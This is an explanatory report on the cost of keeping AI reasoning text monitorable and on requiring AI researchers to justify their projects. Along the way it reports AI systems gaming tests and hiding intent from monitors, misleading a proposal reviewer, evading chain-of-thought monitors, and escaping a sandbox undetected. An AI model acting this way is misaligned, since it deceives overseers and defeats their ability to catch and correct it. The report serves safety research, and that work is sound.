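# The chain-of-thought monitorability tax and whether AI researchers should have to explain their research directions

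## What two demands for readable reasoning are being compared?

The monitorability tax is what an AI developer gives up so that people can keep checking a model by reading its written reasoning. Many current models work through a problem in text before they answer or act, and that text often shows when a model is about to cheat. Some changes that would make models more capable or cheaper to run would also make the text less informative, so a developer who wants to keep monitoring it may have to forgo those changes. IAPS's *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a think-tank paper, defines the tax as the developer's overall cost of preserving monitorability and weighs it against the benefit to society.

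Overseers face a similar choice when AI systems do research. An AI researcher (in this report, an AI system that chooses and carries out research, as opposed to a human researcher) has to decide which projects deserve computing time. If it learned to do this from a record of which past projects succeeded, it may choose well but be unable to give reasons its overseers would accept. They can require reasons and lose some good projects, or accept its choices without an explanation.

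The first demand is that developers keep the reasoning text readable and not train on it. The second is that the AI researcher explain a direction before spending resources on it. The two demands concern different pieces of text, although they sound alike.

### Reasoning models and monitors

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In 2024 OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which are trained to write many tokens of working, called a chain-of-thought (CoT), before the final answer. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, an October 2026 article in the newsletter Understanding AI, compares this to giving the model a notepad.

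Nearly all leading models use the transformer design, which passes information through a fixed stack of layers for each token. To carry out a chain of steps much longer than the stack, a model has to write intermediate results into its chain of thought (CoT) and read them back. For this reason, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a position paper with authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, describes the CoT as working memory for hard tasks.

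Developers train these models largely by reinforcement learning on outcomes. The model attempts a problem many times, a grader checks only the final result (such as whether a program passes its tests), and training makes the successful attempts, including their reasoning, more likely. Korbak and colleagues see both an opportunity and a danger in leaving the reasoning ungraded. The CoT can contain things that training punishes in a model's outputs, such as an intention to misbehave. But with enough of this training, it may also drift from plain English into something no human can follow.

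A monitor is a person or a second AI model that reads a model's reasoning, actions or both to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from what a model writes and does. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one that has the same intention but doesn't write it down.

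Monitorability is easy to confuse with legibility, which is whether a human can follow the text, and with faithfulness, which is whether the text reflects the process that produced the answer. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) count a chain of thought as legible even when it is confused or uninformative about the final output. They don't try to measure faithfulness because, they argue, nobody can yet fully interpret a model's internal computation as a reasoning process. Similarly, a reviewer can see whether the rationale for a research project reads well but can't directly see whether it is why the AI researcher chose the project.

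### Research taste and where it comes from

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes research taste as the industry's name for an intuition about which ideas will work. It matters because researchers have to judge ideas before doing the work, when they have no results to point to.

A model can acquire taste by imitating experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces a benchmark that measures how well models match expert judgement. Experienced AI safety researchers scored proposals written by a model, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals for which at least one researcher had a clear and confident preference. *TASTE* estimates that other human researchers agree with those preferences 77% of the time, while the best model tested, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. *IdeaTaste* (2026)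 uses a related standard based on the whole research community, scoring AI systems on whether they predict the work that human researchers go on to publish. A model trained on data like this would struggle to surpass the researchers it learned from, but it would probably favour projects that some human could give reasons for.

A model can also learn from how research turned out. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, gathered about 720,000 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. Their model reads both titles and abstracts, writes some reasoning and picks a paper. It gets a reward of 1 for picking the more cited paper and 0 otherwise, with no reward for the reasoning itself. This training raised a 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy on held-out pairs from 69.7% to 82.7%. Citations only partly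 measure how research turned out, because they reflect what other scientists chose to build on. The model is therefore still learning opinion, although it is later opinion from more people. Experimental results would be a cleaner training signal, and *rTaste* (2026) lists several attempts to have models predict them.

Because that reward is all-or-nothing, training on outcomes could produce judgment that doesn't follow reasons people would recognize. Suppose one correct pick rests on an argument any reviewer would endorse, and another rests on a combination of faint cues in the wording of two abstracts. Both score 1. Over hundreds of thousands of examples, training strengthens whatever predicts the winner, whether or not people have a name for it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) raise the similar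 worry that methods for aligning superintelligent systems may rest on alien heuristics, learned from patterns in vast amounts of data, that humans cannot follow. They are writing about arguments for a safety solution, and applying the worry to the choice of projects is a further step.

It is unclear how often this happens with current systems, and some evidence points the other way. Anthropic suggests that AI researchers might succeed in directions that a human researcher with excellent taste would have given up on, but it attributes this to the sheer number of cheap experiments, which substitutes for taste. In *IdeaTaste*, experts judging blind rated AI proposals with no counterpart in the human literature as less feasible and less likely to succeed than human papers that also lacked a match. So an odd choice by a current system is probably bad more often than visionary. However, the judges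 were human experts, and a good system trained on outcomes would sometimes be right to choose ideas that such experts reject.

### What each demand asks for

The Frontier Model Forum's *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, presents the demand on developers as a set of norms. Developers should avoid training CoTs to "look nice" and should prefer designs in which long reasoning has to pass through the text. They might also reject an algorithm that adds a little capability but makes the CoT much less legible. The brief qualifies these norms with "all else equal" and says that rewarding good reasoning steps, which can mean training on the CoT, may turn out to be better.

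The reasoning text is left alone because a model under pressure to make it look innocent may drop the incriminating sentences and keep the behaviour, which researchers call obfuscation. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the company has tried to follow a rule of not supervising the reasoning process. It hid the CoT from users of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, mainly to protect the text from such pressure.

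Restraint in training is not enough to keep reasoning readable, because a model's design also affects how much of its reasoning it writes down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra feeds information from later layers back into earlier ones, so it can do more thinking per written token. OpenAI's documentation, as quoted by Understanding AI, reports a substantial decrease in CoT monitorability compared with earlier models. In an open letter, three former OpenAI safety employees ask frontier companies not to go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability while the companies still rely on it for safety. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that models will become harder to monitor through their CoT as they scale.

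No comparable statement exists of the demand on AI researchers. Its mild form requires an AI researcher to record a rationale before it gets computing time. Its strict form is an approval gate, where the project runs only if a reviewer accepts the rationale.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, come closest in practice to requiring AI researchers to explain their research directions. Their AI researchers, which run on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, look for training methods that reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy in small models. Before each attempt, the AI researcher ranks a few candidate methods and describes its top choice in a "mini-paper" with a motivation, at least five references, the training objective, the data and the configuration. The system freezes this document before any results exist, which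 keeps the AI researcher from changing its explanation to fit them. One AI monitor then checks the code for rule violations, and another rejects the method if the code differs materially from the mini-paper or if the mini-paper omits a detail needed to reproduce the run.

Neither monitor evaluates whether the motivation is good, so an AI researcher with only a hunch would pass if it accurately described what it was about to do. The mini-paper must therefore explain the planned work clearly, while the reasons are included for the record. Requiring approval of those reasons would be considerably stricter.

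There are arguments for the stricter version. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* points out that when a person asks an agent to explore without a fixed goal, the person has to evaluate how the agent reached its results as well as the results themselves. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) warns that the volume of AI output may overwhelm human oversight long before its difficulty does. A short rationale is quicker to read than a finished project. Bowkis and colleagues expect human researchers to end up deciding where resources go, much as a funding body does. But they also list steering a body of research among the tasks for which human judgment is systematically flawed, so a gate that relies on human judgment would have the same flaw.

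Few sources compare the two demands directly. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* comes close by distinguishing between evaluating automated research by its output and evaluating the process that produced it. Chen and colleagues use written proposals and CoT monitoring in the same system but don't ask whether the case for one supports the other. The comparison is therefore largely inference. Sources support the findings about CoT, but usually not the step from those findings to research directions.

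### The trace, the proposal and the later explanation

An AI researcher that picks a project can leave behind three texts, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

An AI researcher's reasons for picking a project can appear in three texts: the trace, which is the chain of thought (CoT) in which it made the pick, the proposal it wrote to get the project approved, and the explanation it writes when someone later asks why. The chain-of-thought debate is about the trace. The central hope in that debate is that the trace will show things that a text written for readers would not, because nobody grades it and the model needs it for its own work. The proposal and the later explanation are both written for readers.

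The mini-paper system provides examples of the gap between trace and proposal. Chen and colleagues scanned the full record of all 1,601 attempts, including CoTs, and confirmed cheating in 39. In eight of those, the AI researcher had tried to mislead the proposal reviewer about a banned plan. In one trace, the AI researcher notes that the planned training data does exactly what the test does, then writes, "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". A reviewer who read only the proposal would have seen only the second description. Eight cases in 1,601 is not many, and this kind of scan mostly finds what the AI researcher wrote down or did openly.

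The gap appears more often in ordinary question answering. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gave open-weight reasoning models misleading hints. When a model acknowledged a hint's influence in its trace, it left this out of the visible answer 55.4% of the time. In 11.8% of the cases where a hint had an effect, the model mentioned it in neither text. The trace was therefore a much better source than the answer, but still incomplete. Emmons and colleagues add that on tasks too simple to need written reasoning, the CoT itself may be a rationalisation after the fact. It is unclear whether choosing one project from several is simple in this sense.

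The later explanation is weaker evidence of why the AI researcher made a choice, because it comes after the choice and cannot have contributed to it. The AI researcher may not even have the trace of its original reasoning to consult. In the mini-paper system, every attempt begins in a fresh session, with a memory file of what the AI researcher has tried and how it scored. If asked a day later why it preferred one method, it would have to reconstruct its reasons from those notes.

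Some text is both reasoning and communication. Pachocki notes that current models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and that developers have to supervise many of these messages. A post on a forum shared by several AI researchers is part of their thinking, but they also write it for an audience.

### An AI researcher picks the project ranked last

In a hypothetical case, an AI researcher has computing time for only one of four alignment projects. Project A is a better test for dishonest answers. Project B repeats a promising training method on a larger model. Project C is a tool for reading a model's internal activity. Project D is a study of whether the order of a model's training examples affects its behavior much later. The human reviewers rank the projects A, B, C, D. The AI researcher, whose taste comes from training on past outcomes, picks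 D.

In its trace, the AI researcher writes a few lines on each project and then remarks that D looks strongest. Its proposal contains two pages of sensible motivation for D. When a reviewer later asks why it passed over A, it writes a new paragraph about how crowded that area is, which it never mentioned in the trace. All three texts are consistent with any of these explanations: D is a good project for reasons the AI researcher cannot put into words, choosing D is a mistake, or D appeals to the AI researcher because its measure of success would be easy to inflate.

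The reviewers' ranking is not a very stable standard either. When Baig and colleagues collected preferences between proposals, estimated agreement among human researchers was 53% before discussion. After discussion it was 68%, even for preferences held with strong confidence. Chen and colleagues found that 30 runs starting from a human researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the AI researcher chose its own direction. But those runs had a score to improve, and each attempt took about half an hour of training, so a poor first idea wasted little time, whereas the AI researcher choosing among four projects has computing time for only one.

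## What does it cost to keep a model's reasoning readable?

Overseers considering whether to demand an explanation for project D will want to know what developers would have to give up. Since early 2025, developers have argued about how much they sacrifice by keeping chains of thought readable, and they have some numbers. The phrase "monitorability tax" covers at least four different sacrifices. A developer might give up a way of training the model, pay for more computing, accept a less accurate model or pass over a more efficient design. These sacrifices differ a lot in size, and developers can sometimes avoid them.

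### Leaving the reasoning out of training

In March 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues introduced the phrase "monitorability tax" in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They used a monitor to read the reasoning of OpenAI's coding agents and flag cheating, then tried penalizing an agent in training whenever the monitor flagged it. After a little of this training, the agent solved more tasks honestly and cheated no more than it would have without the penalty. With more training, it learned to cheat without writing about it. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that developers avoid putting strong training pressure on the reasoning. The tax is the improvement a developer gives up by following that advice.

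That improvement is real but hard to get. In the experiment, the researchers could count cheating without the monitor by undoing the agent's changes to the tests and running them again. A developer with a count like that could train against the monitor, stop before the agent began hiding things, and end up with a better model that was equally safe. Baker and colleagues make this point, and add that nobody may have such a count on more complex tasks. The size of this tax therefore depends on whether the developer can tell when to stop, since a developer who can't tell is giving up a gain it could not have taken safely.

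The benefit to the developer is easier to measure than the cost. While OpenAI was training a frontier model, two cheats spread through nearly all of its coding environments. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the testing framework skip them. A monitor that saw only the agent's actions and outputs caught 60% of these cheats, while one that also read the reasoning caught 95%. Reading the reasoning slightly lowered precision, from 81% to 77%, though some of the apparent false alarms may have been other kinds of cheating.

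Developers can easily achieve some of the goals of training on a model's reasoning in other ways. For example, a company that wants to show users how a model thinks without revealing a recipe for a dangerous chemical can have a second model summarize the reasoning and leave the original text unchanged. Baker and colleagues doubt that developers can so easily replace the capability gains or cost savings that come from training on the reasoning. They also count more expensive inference (running a model, as opposed to training it) as part of the tax, so "monitorability tax" had more than one meaning from the start.

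### Thinking longer with a smaller model

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which presents the results of *Monitoring Monitorability* by Guan and colleagues, describes the tax mainly as a computing cost. A large model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of its thinking in its internal activations, while a smaller model has to write more down. A developer who planned to run a large model at a low reasoning setting could instead run a smaller one for longer, getting a similar score and more text to monitor.

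To test this, the researchers needed a way to measure monitorability. They built 13 evaluations of three kinds:

- In an intervention evaluation, they change something in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint, and see whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the model's behavior.
- In a process evaluation, they use a problem with only a few valid solutions, such as a proof that needs one of certain theorems. Experts list the solutions, and the monitor has to say which steps the model took.
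- In an outcome-property evaluation, they can check some property of the result independently, such as whether code cheats its tests, and the monitor has to predict that property.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) computes the score, called g-mean², as the true positive rate (how often the monitor flags a case that has the property) times the true negative rate (how often it clears a case that doesn't). Suppose a model relies on a hint in 50 runs and ignores it in 200. If the monitor flags 40 of the 50 and clears 180 of the 200, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that never flagged anything would be right in 80% of these runs but would score 0 × 1 = 0. One that flagged half the runs at random would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

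Intervention evaluations need a correction, because a model sometimes gives the hinted answer without needing the hint. If it gives that answer in 60% of runs with the hint and 12% without, the hint is responsible for at least (60 − 12)/60 = 80% of the hinted answers. If the monitor flags 60% of the hinted answers, the standard correction divides 60 by 80 to get a true positive rate of 75%. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Learning to Be Monitored* that this is the most favorable reading, since it assumes that every flag landed on a run where the hint made the difference. If as many flags as possible landed on the other 20%, the monitor caught only (60 + 80 − 100)/80 = 50% of the answers that depended on the hint.

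This gap is wide enough to change conclusions. On one task, Fu and colleagues trained a small model to be more monitorable, and its score rose by 12.45 points on the favorable reading and fell by 6.22 on the unfavorable one. Chance can also inflate scores. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which a developer uses g-mean² for its own model, describes using one batch of responses to decide which problems the intervention really affects and a fresh batch to compute the score, as a precaution.

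To measure what a developer gives up by using a smaller model, OpenAI trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, gave them all reinforcement learning on the same maths, science and coding tasks, and ran each at several levels of reasoning effort. Small models at high effort could match larger models at low effort and were easier to monitor, but they used more compute. If the developer would otherwise have spent that extra compute on letting the large model think longer, it loses some capability instead. OpenAI uses "monitorability tax" for both the extra compute and the lost capability, and describes the trade as slightly less capability for far more monitorability.

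If, hypothetically, the small model cost a tenth as much per token but needed thirty times as many tokens, each answer would cost three times as much. Answers may also take longer, and OpenAI's comparison left out waiting time. The researchers trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one was noticeably off the trend. They also measured capability on problems much like the ones in training, so "slightly" is a fair summary for maths, science and coding questions but only a guess for other tasks.

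A developer can avoid longer reasoning on every task by asking follow-up questions only when something looks odd. In preliminary tests, OpenAI kept the original reasoning in view and asked models questions such as whether they had used a hint, which helped monitors do better. Most of the benefit came from the new reasoning the model wrote before it replied. Monitors that saw only the reply improved less. A reviewer who asks an AI researcher why it picked project D would therefore miss the more informative part by reading only the reply.

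Developers can also give up some monitorability to save tokens, by training a model to reason more briefly. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, and had another model rate its reasoning from 0 to 4 for completeness and legibility combined. On a set of hard science questions, the average fell from 3.79 to 3.48. They then trained the shortened model to write reasoning that was more informative about the output that followed, which recovered 56.3% of the loss while keeping 80.2% of the token savings. On competition maths, the same training recovered only 23.6% of the loss and gave up more than a quarter of the savings. These figures are closer to an exchange rate between tokens and monitorability than anything in the comparison of model sizes, although the initial drop was small and the ratings came from a model.

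### Training a model to be readable

A developer may instead reward readable text and find that the model gives fewer correct answers. The best-known early case is from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Its R1-Zero model learned to reason only from rewards for correct answers and correct formatting. It was good at maths, but its chain of thought was hard to read and mixed languages, especially English and Chinese. For the next model, R1, the company added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the target language. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) calls the resulting loss of performance "slight". Maths scores stayed about the same and coding got a little worse.

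The same paper reports larger differences, but they don't isolate the effect of readability. R1-Zero scored 77.9% on the AIME 2024 maths competition, the first intermediate version of R1 scored 59.0%, and the finished R1 scored 79.8%. DeepSeek attributes the 19-point drop to the small set of human-like examples it used at that stage, and several other things changed before the final model. The switching between languages does seem to have been useful, however. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that a model free to mix English and Chinese was significantly more accurate on a maths benchmark than the same model restricted to one language.

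Keeping to one language is a minimal standard of readability. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used a stricter one in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, which was that a reader should be able to check the solution. They first trained a model on grade-school maths with rewards only for correct answers. Its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and human contractors with 45 seconds per solution got worse at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones.

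Their remedy was a game between a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct. In its "helpful" role, the prover earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in its "sneaky" role, for wrong solutions that do. The researchers then retrain the verifier on the prover's new solutions and start another round. A verifier with about a thousandth of the prover's compute worked well, one with a ten-thousandth made training unstable, and one as big as the prover led to accurate solutions that people found hard to check.

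After several rounds, contractors could check the helpful solutions as well as they could check the original model's, and the prover had become much more accurate than that model. But it was still less accurate than the model trained only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) put the prover's accuracy on grade-school maths at roughly 60%, against 80% for the model trained only for correctness, which is a large loss.

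Kim and Lee argue that the tax comes from training one model to be both correct and easy to check. They instead train a solver only to be correct, then freeze it. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solver's work in a form the verifier can check, keeping the same final answer. With small models on similar problems, the solver got 57.0% right and the translator 56.9%, while a prover trained in the older way got 22.3%. They ran no tests with human readers, and they note that the older prover may also have scored low because it had no room to think before writing its proof.

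If the result holds up, it removes the tax partly by lowering the standard for faithfulness. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful when its final answer matches the solver's, which happened 99.8% of the time. The translator doesn't have to report how the solver reached that answer. This is fine for a maths problem, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who thought of it, but it doesn't help a monitor detect what the solver was trying to do.

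Current models, trained in the ordinary way, show a similar tension. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested 12 of them on how useful their reasoning was to weaker models. GPT-OSS-120B was among the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked 11th on usefulness, while QwQ ranked near the top with 51% accuracy. The comparison covers only 12 models, which differ in many ways, so it can't show that greater accuracy makes reasoning less useful. Weaker models also may not struggle with the same passages that people do.

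### Passing over designs that think without writing

Baker and colleagues say developers may be tempted to use designs that do more computation per token, because shorter reasoning is cheaper and faster. A looped model, for instance, passes its internal state through the same layers several times before writing the next token. GPT-6 Astra is another example.

There doesn't seem to be a published figure for what a developer loses by refusing such a design. Developers that refuse never learn exactly what they would have saved, and the others have little reason to publish the comparison. Researchers have at least begun to measure how such designs affect monitoring. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) scores looped models using monitors that see the chain of thought, the actions or both.

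*Monitorable-by-design architectures for a post-Astra world* (2026) proposes a different kind of design, which would split a model into specialized modules and run only some of them for each token. Based on similar approaches, the paper roughly estimates the penalty at a few percentage points and suggests that the compute saved during inference might make up for it. The model might also need more parameters and specially labeled training data. The design is only a proposal, and the estimate doesn't account for the possibility that internal reasoning keeps getting better, in which case the penalty for doing without it would grow every year.

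### When readability comes free

Sometimes a model becomes easier to monitor without any tradeoff. OpenAI tracked monitorability during two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found that it rose early on and then stayed roughly level. Other researchers had seen the same early rise, which came to be known as a "free gift" of training on tasks with checkable answers.

Xiong and colleagues tested how reliably monitorability improves when training doesn't reward it. They trained two small models, with 4 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on different kinds of data, rewarding only correct answers and format, and tracked g-mean², a measure of monitorability. The table gives the gain in g-mean² on science, code and some general questions, averaged across the two models. The later gain is relative to the best score in the first 300 steps.

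| Training data | Gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All kinds together | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Maths | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Instruction-following data, which reward a model for obeying explicit constraints, helped most at first, and more varied data helped later. Science data had little effect on average, but they made the larger model's reasoning behind code answers considerably harder to monitor. Xiong and colleagues also tried training for 600 steps on everything else, then 600 steps on instruction following. The larger model's peak score was 0.639, compared with 0.542 for training without instruction following, although it also had more training in total. But training on instruction following alone made the smaller model substantially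 worse at other tasks.

More capable versions of a model were not reliably easier or harder to monitor, and the direction of the relationship varied by model and subject. When Xiong and colleagues doubled the maximum response length in training from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, the average monitorability score fell from 0.36 to 0.29, while performance rose slightly. This does not contradict OpenAI's finding that longer thinking is easier to monitor, because OpenAI varied how long a finished model thinks, while Xiong and colleagues varied how much a model could write during training.

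The smaller model's monitorability also depended on the difficulty of its training problems, averaging 0.21 after training on hard problems and 0.39 after easy ones. Both models were less monitorable on harder test questions. Xiong and colleagues suspect that when a question is too hard for a model, it uses the hint without mentioning it. This is a bad sign for monitoring the choice of research projects, which is a very hard problem.

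It is also uncertain whether monitorability really improved. The versions that scored best attended more to the prompt and, when composing their answers, less to their own reasoning. Since these tests place their hints in the prompt, a model could score higher without its reasoning having any more influence on its answer. As a check, Xiong and colleagues altered the conclusion of the reasoning to see whether the answer changed with it. The results mostly agreed with the monitorability scores for the larger model, but for the smaller one the agreement was inconsistent outside maths.

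Developers can train for monitorability directly. Anwar and colleagues used a method on shortened reasoning that kept or improved accuracy on the two benchmarks where they checked it. The method departs from the rule of leaving the reasoning alone, but they argue that it is less risky than training against a monitor, because it involves no monitor for the model to learn to evade.

### Which of these costs would an AI researcher incur?

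Nobody seems to have measured these costs for research directions. The existing figures come mostly from maths, science and coding.

Of these costs, the loss of accuracy has the closest counterpart in choosing research projects. Suppose developers train an AI researcher both to pick projects that succeed and to convince a reviewer, much as Kirchner and colleagues trained their prover. It would probably stop picking some good projects, possibly including project D, because the evidence for them is hard to put into words. A separate model could write the rationale instead, as in Kim and Lee's experiment, and the picks would be as good as before. But reviewers would be reading reasons that may have had nothing to do with the choice. The verifier in that experiment also learned from an answer key. Reviewers of research proposals have no answer key until the project is over, so there is less to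 stop the separate model from making a persuasive case for a bad project.

An approval gate adds a source of loss that the maths experiments don't have, because it rejects whole projects. In those experiments, the translator keeps the solver's answer even when the verifier doesn't accept it. The size of the loss depends on which project runs instead. If the rejected projects would have done worse than their replacements, the gate improves the research and the tax is negative.

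Computing is a smaller worry, since writing a few pages of rationale takes little compute compared with the experiments they are meant to justify. The reviewer's time is scarcer, but it hardly figures in the chain-of-thought measurements because AI models do most of the monitoring. Using a smaller model that thinks longer would help only if writing more helps a model choose a research direction, and results on maths and coding don't show whether it does.

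Every accepted or rejected proposal is a label that developers will be tempted to train on. If overseers want to keep using rationales as evidence, developers will have to forgo the improvement from that training, the same sacrifice that Baker and colleagues recommend for the chain of thought. This restraint would also come late, because developers already train models to write well for readers, and proposals are written for readers.

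Asking for research proposals hardly affects efficient architectures. It doesn't rule out any design, because a model that did all its thinking internally could still write a fluent proposal. Overseers who want to compare the proposal with the model's reasoning trace do need the trace to be informative, but a developer that already keeps its models' reasoning readable for other reasons has already accepted any loss of efficiency this involves.

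## Does choosing a research direction require written-out reasoning?

Overseers give up little to get readable reasoning when a model has to write out its reasoning to solve the problem. The developer doesn't need to reward the model for showing its work, and the monitor just reads what is already there. So it matters a lot whether a model has to write out its reasoning to choose project D over project A. A long proof clearly requires writing, but a model may be able to choose among four projects without it.

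### Why hard problems leave a trace

Korbak and colleagues' argument rests on the transformer's fixed stack of layers. A layer can use what lower layers have computed about the current token and earlier ones, but information can pass from a higher layer back to a lower one only through the text. The model picks a token at the top of the stack, and that token enters at the bottom in the next step.

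Suppose a model has 100 layers, each layer does one step of reasoning, and a problem takes 5,000 steps, each of which needs the result of the one before. The model can do at most 100 steps before it has to write something down, so it must write down intermediate results at least 49 times. If the 5,000 steps didn't depend on each other, the model could do many of them in parallel in one layer and might not need to write at all. Whether a model has to write therefore depends on how many steps must happen in sequence, rather than on the total amount of work.

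Getting from this to a safety measure takes a few more steps:

1. The worst things an AI system could do, such as sabotage or copying itself out of its developer's control, require planning ahead and avoiding detection, which are long chains of reasoning.
2. The model therefore has to write some of that planning down.
3. It writes in ordinary language, because it learned to use words from human text.
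4. A monitor that reads the text has a good chance of noticing.

Korbak and colleagues hedge nearly all of this. Some dangerous actions may not take much reasoning, especially once people routinely trust AI systems with high-stakes tasks. A model could start using words in ways no human can decode. Even on a hard task, the text might contain only the harmless parts of the reasoning while the incriminating parts stay in the model's internal activations.

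Korbak and colleagues also distinguish a model that needs to write out its reasoning from one that merely tends to. Models often think out loud on problems they could do silently, and monitors benefit from that too. But a tendency can disappear in training, and they couldn't tell how much of monitoring's success so far depended on it. *Monitoring Monitorability* contains some sign of the difference. In the two large training runs where Guan and colleagues found that monitorability held up on average, the CoT got shorter and monitorability fell on some tasks that the models could manage with less reasoning.

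### How much models can do without writing

The claim that models can do little without written reasoning is much less true now, though it was a reasonable assumption when Korbak and colleagues published their argument in July 2025.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses maths competition problems to measure no-CoT capability, which is how hard a task a model can do without writing out any reasoning. It rates each problem by how many minutes a strong student would need, although the model answers almost at once, and finds the rating at which a model gets half the problems right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the institute's results as 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. By December the institute put Astra at about 40 minutes and no earlier model above about 6, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

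Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its score, but an independent estimate on a wider range of tasks was similar. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The estimate can't be more exact because Astra solved nearly everything in the test. Astra did much better than earlier models on tasks where each step depends on the one before, which are the tasks that should most require writing if the working-memory argument is right.

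None of this refutes the argument, since a model still has to write out its reasoning once the chain exceeds some length. But more tasks now fall below that length. A problem that takes a student 40 minutes may also require only a fairly short chain for a model that can try many approaches in parallel.

### How well models can control what they write

A monitor also depends on the model being unable to edit its reasoning at will. In March 2026 this looked like a safe assumption. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* used more than 13,000 tasks, made by adding an instruction about the reasoning itself to existing benchmark problems, such as to write it only in lowercase or to avoid certain words. The rate at which a model followed these instructions, called its CoT controllability, ranged from 0.1% to 15.4% across 13 models. Models often noted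 in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but continued anyway.

Larger models had somewhat more control, but control fell when models thought for longer. It also fell with reinforcement learning, by more than a factor of ten in one small model. OpenAI described the test as an early warning and said it would publish the scores of future models.

The warning came six months later. In reasoning texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, and Astra 60.9%, according to OpenAI test results reported in Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. In AISI's own test, Astra followed it 93% of the time and Sol 48%. AISI also found that Astra writes in a more compressed style, which people can generally follow but which has more unclear phrases.

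Hiding a plan is harder than following an odd instruction about lowercase letters. OpenAI tested this by giving Astra a programming job and a maths problem to solve secretly while doing it. The researchers chose problems that Astra needs between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. A monitor that checked both Astra's reasoning and its actions for unrelated maths caught it every time.

This is the best evidence that the working-memory argument still holds where a task needs written reasoning. The test was fairly easy, though, because the monitor was set up to look for a particular sort of thing and a page of algebra is hard to disguise. A dishonest plan might be harder to catch, since most of its sentences could also appear in an honest one.

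On tasks that needed less reasoning, Astra was much better than Sol at getting past monitors that saw only its CoT. In one test, just telling Astra in the prompt that a monitor was reading made it write less and get caught less often. Monitors that also saw its actions did far better, and the most sensitive one caught almost everything in a simulated sabotage test. According to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading CoT monitoring in some tests.

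Relying on actions instead of reasoning has its own problems. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties monitors rely on are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. 凤凰网 reports that in a simulation with a monitor that read only actions, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped the most weakly protected sandbox without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out. The figure for earlier models was under 15%. The institute tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

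### Did the architecture do it?

Astra's looped design is called recurrent depth. When OpenAI's use of it became public in September 2026, several safety researchers blamed it for the drop in monitorability or feared where it would lead. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research worried that developers would keep adding loops until models did nearly all their reasoning without text.

Pachocki replied in a public post that the depth of computation in Astra is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In the example above, if the number of layers doubled from 100 to 200, the chain of 5,000 steps would still have to pass through the text at least 24 times, down from 49, but a chain of 150 steps would no longer have to pass through it at all. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki attributes the decline partly to better pretraining, which makes models much smarter even when they write nothing, and partly to models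 getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.

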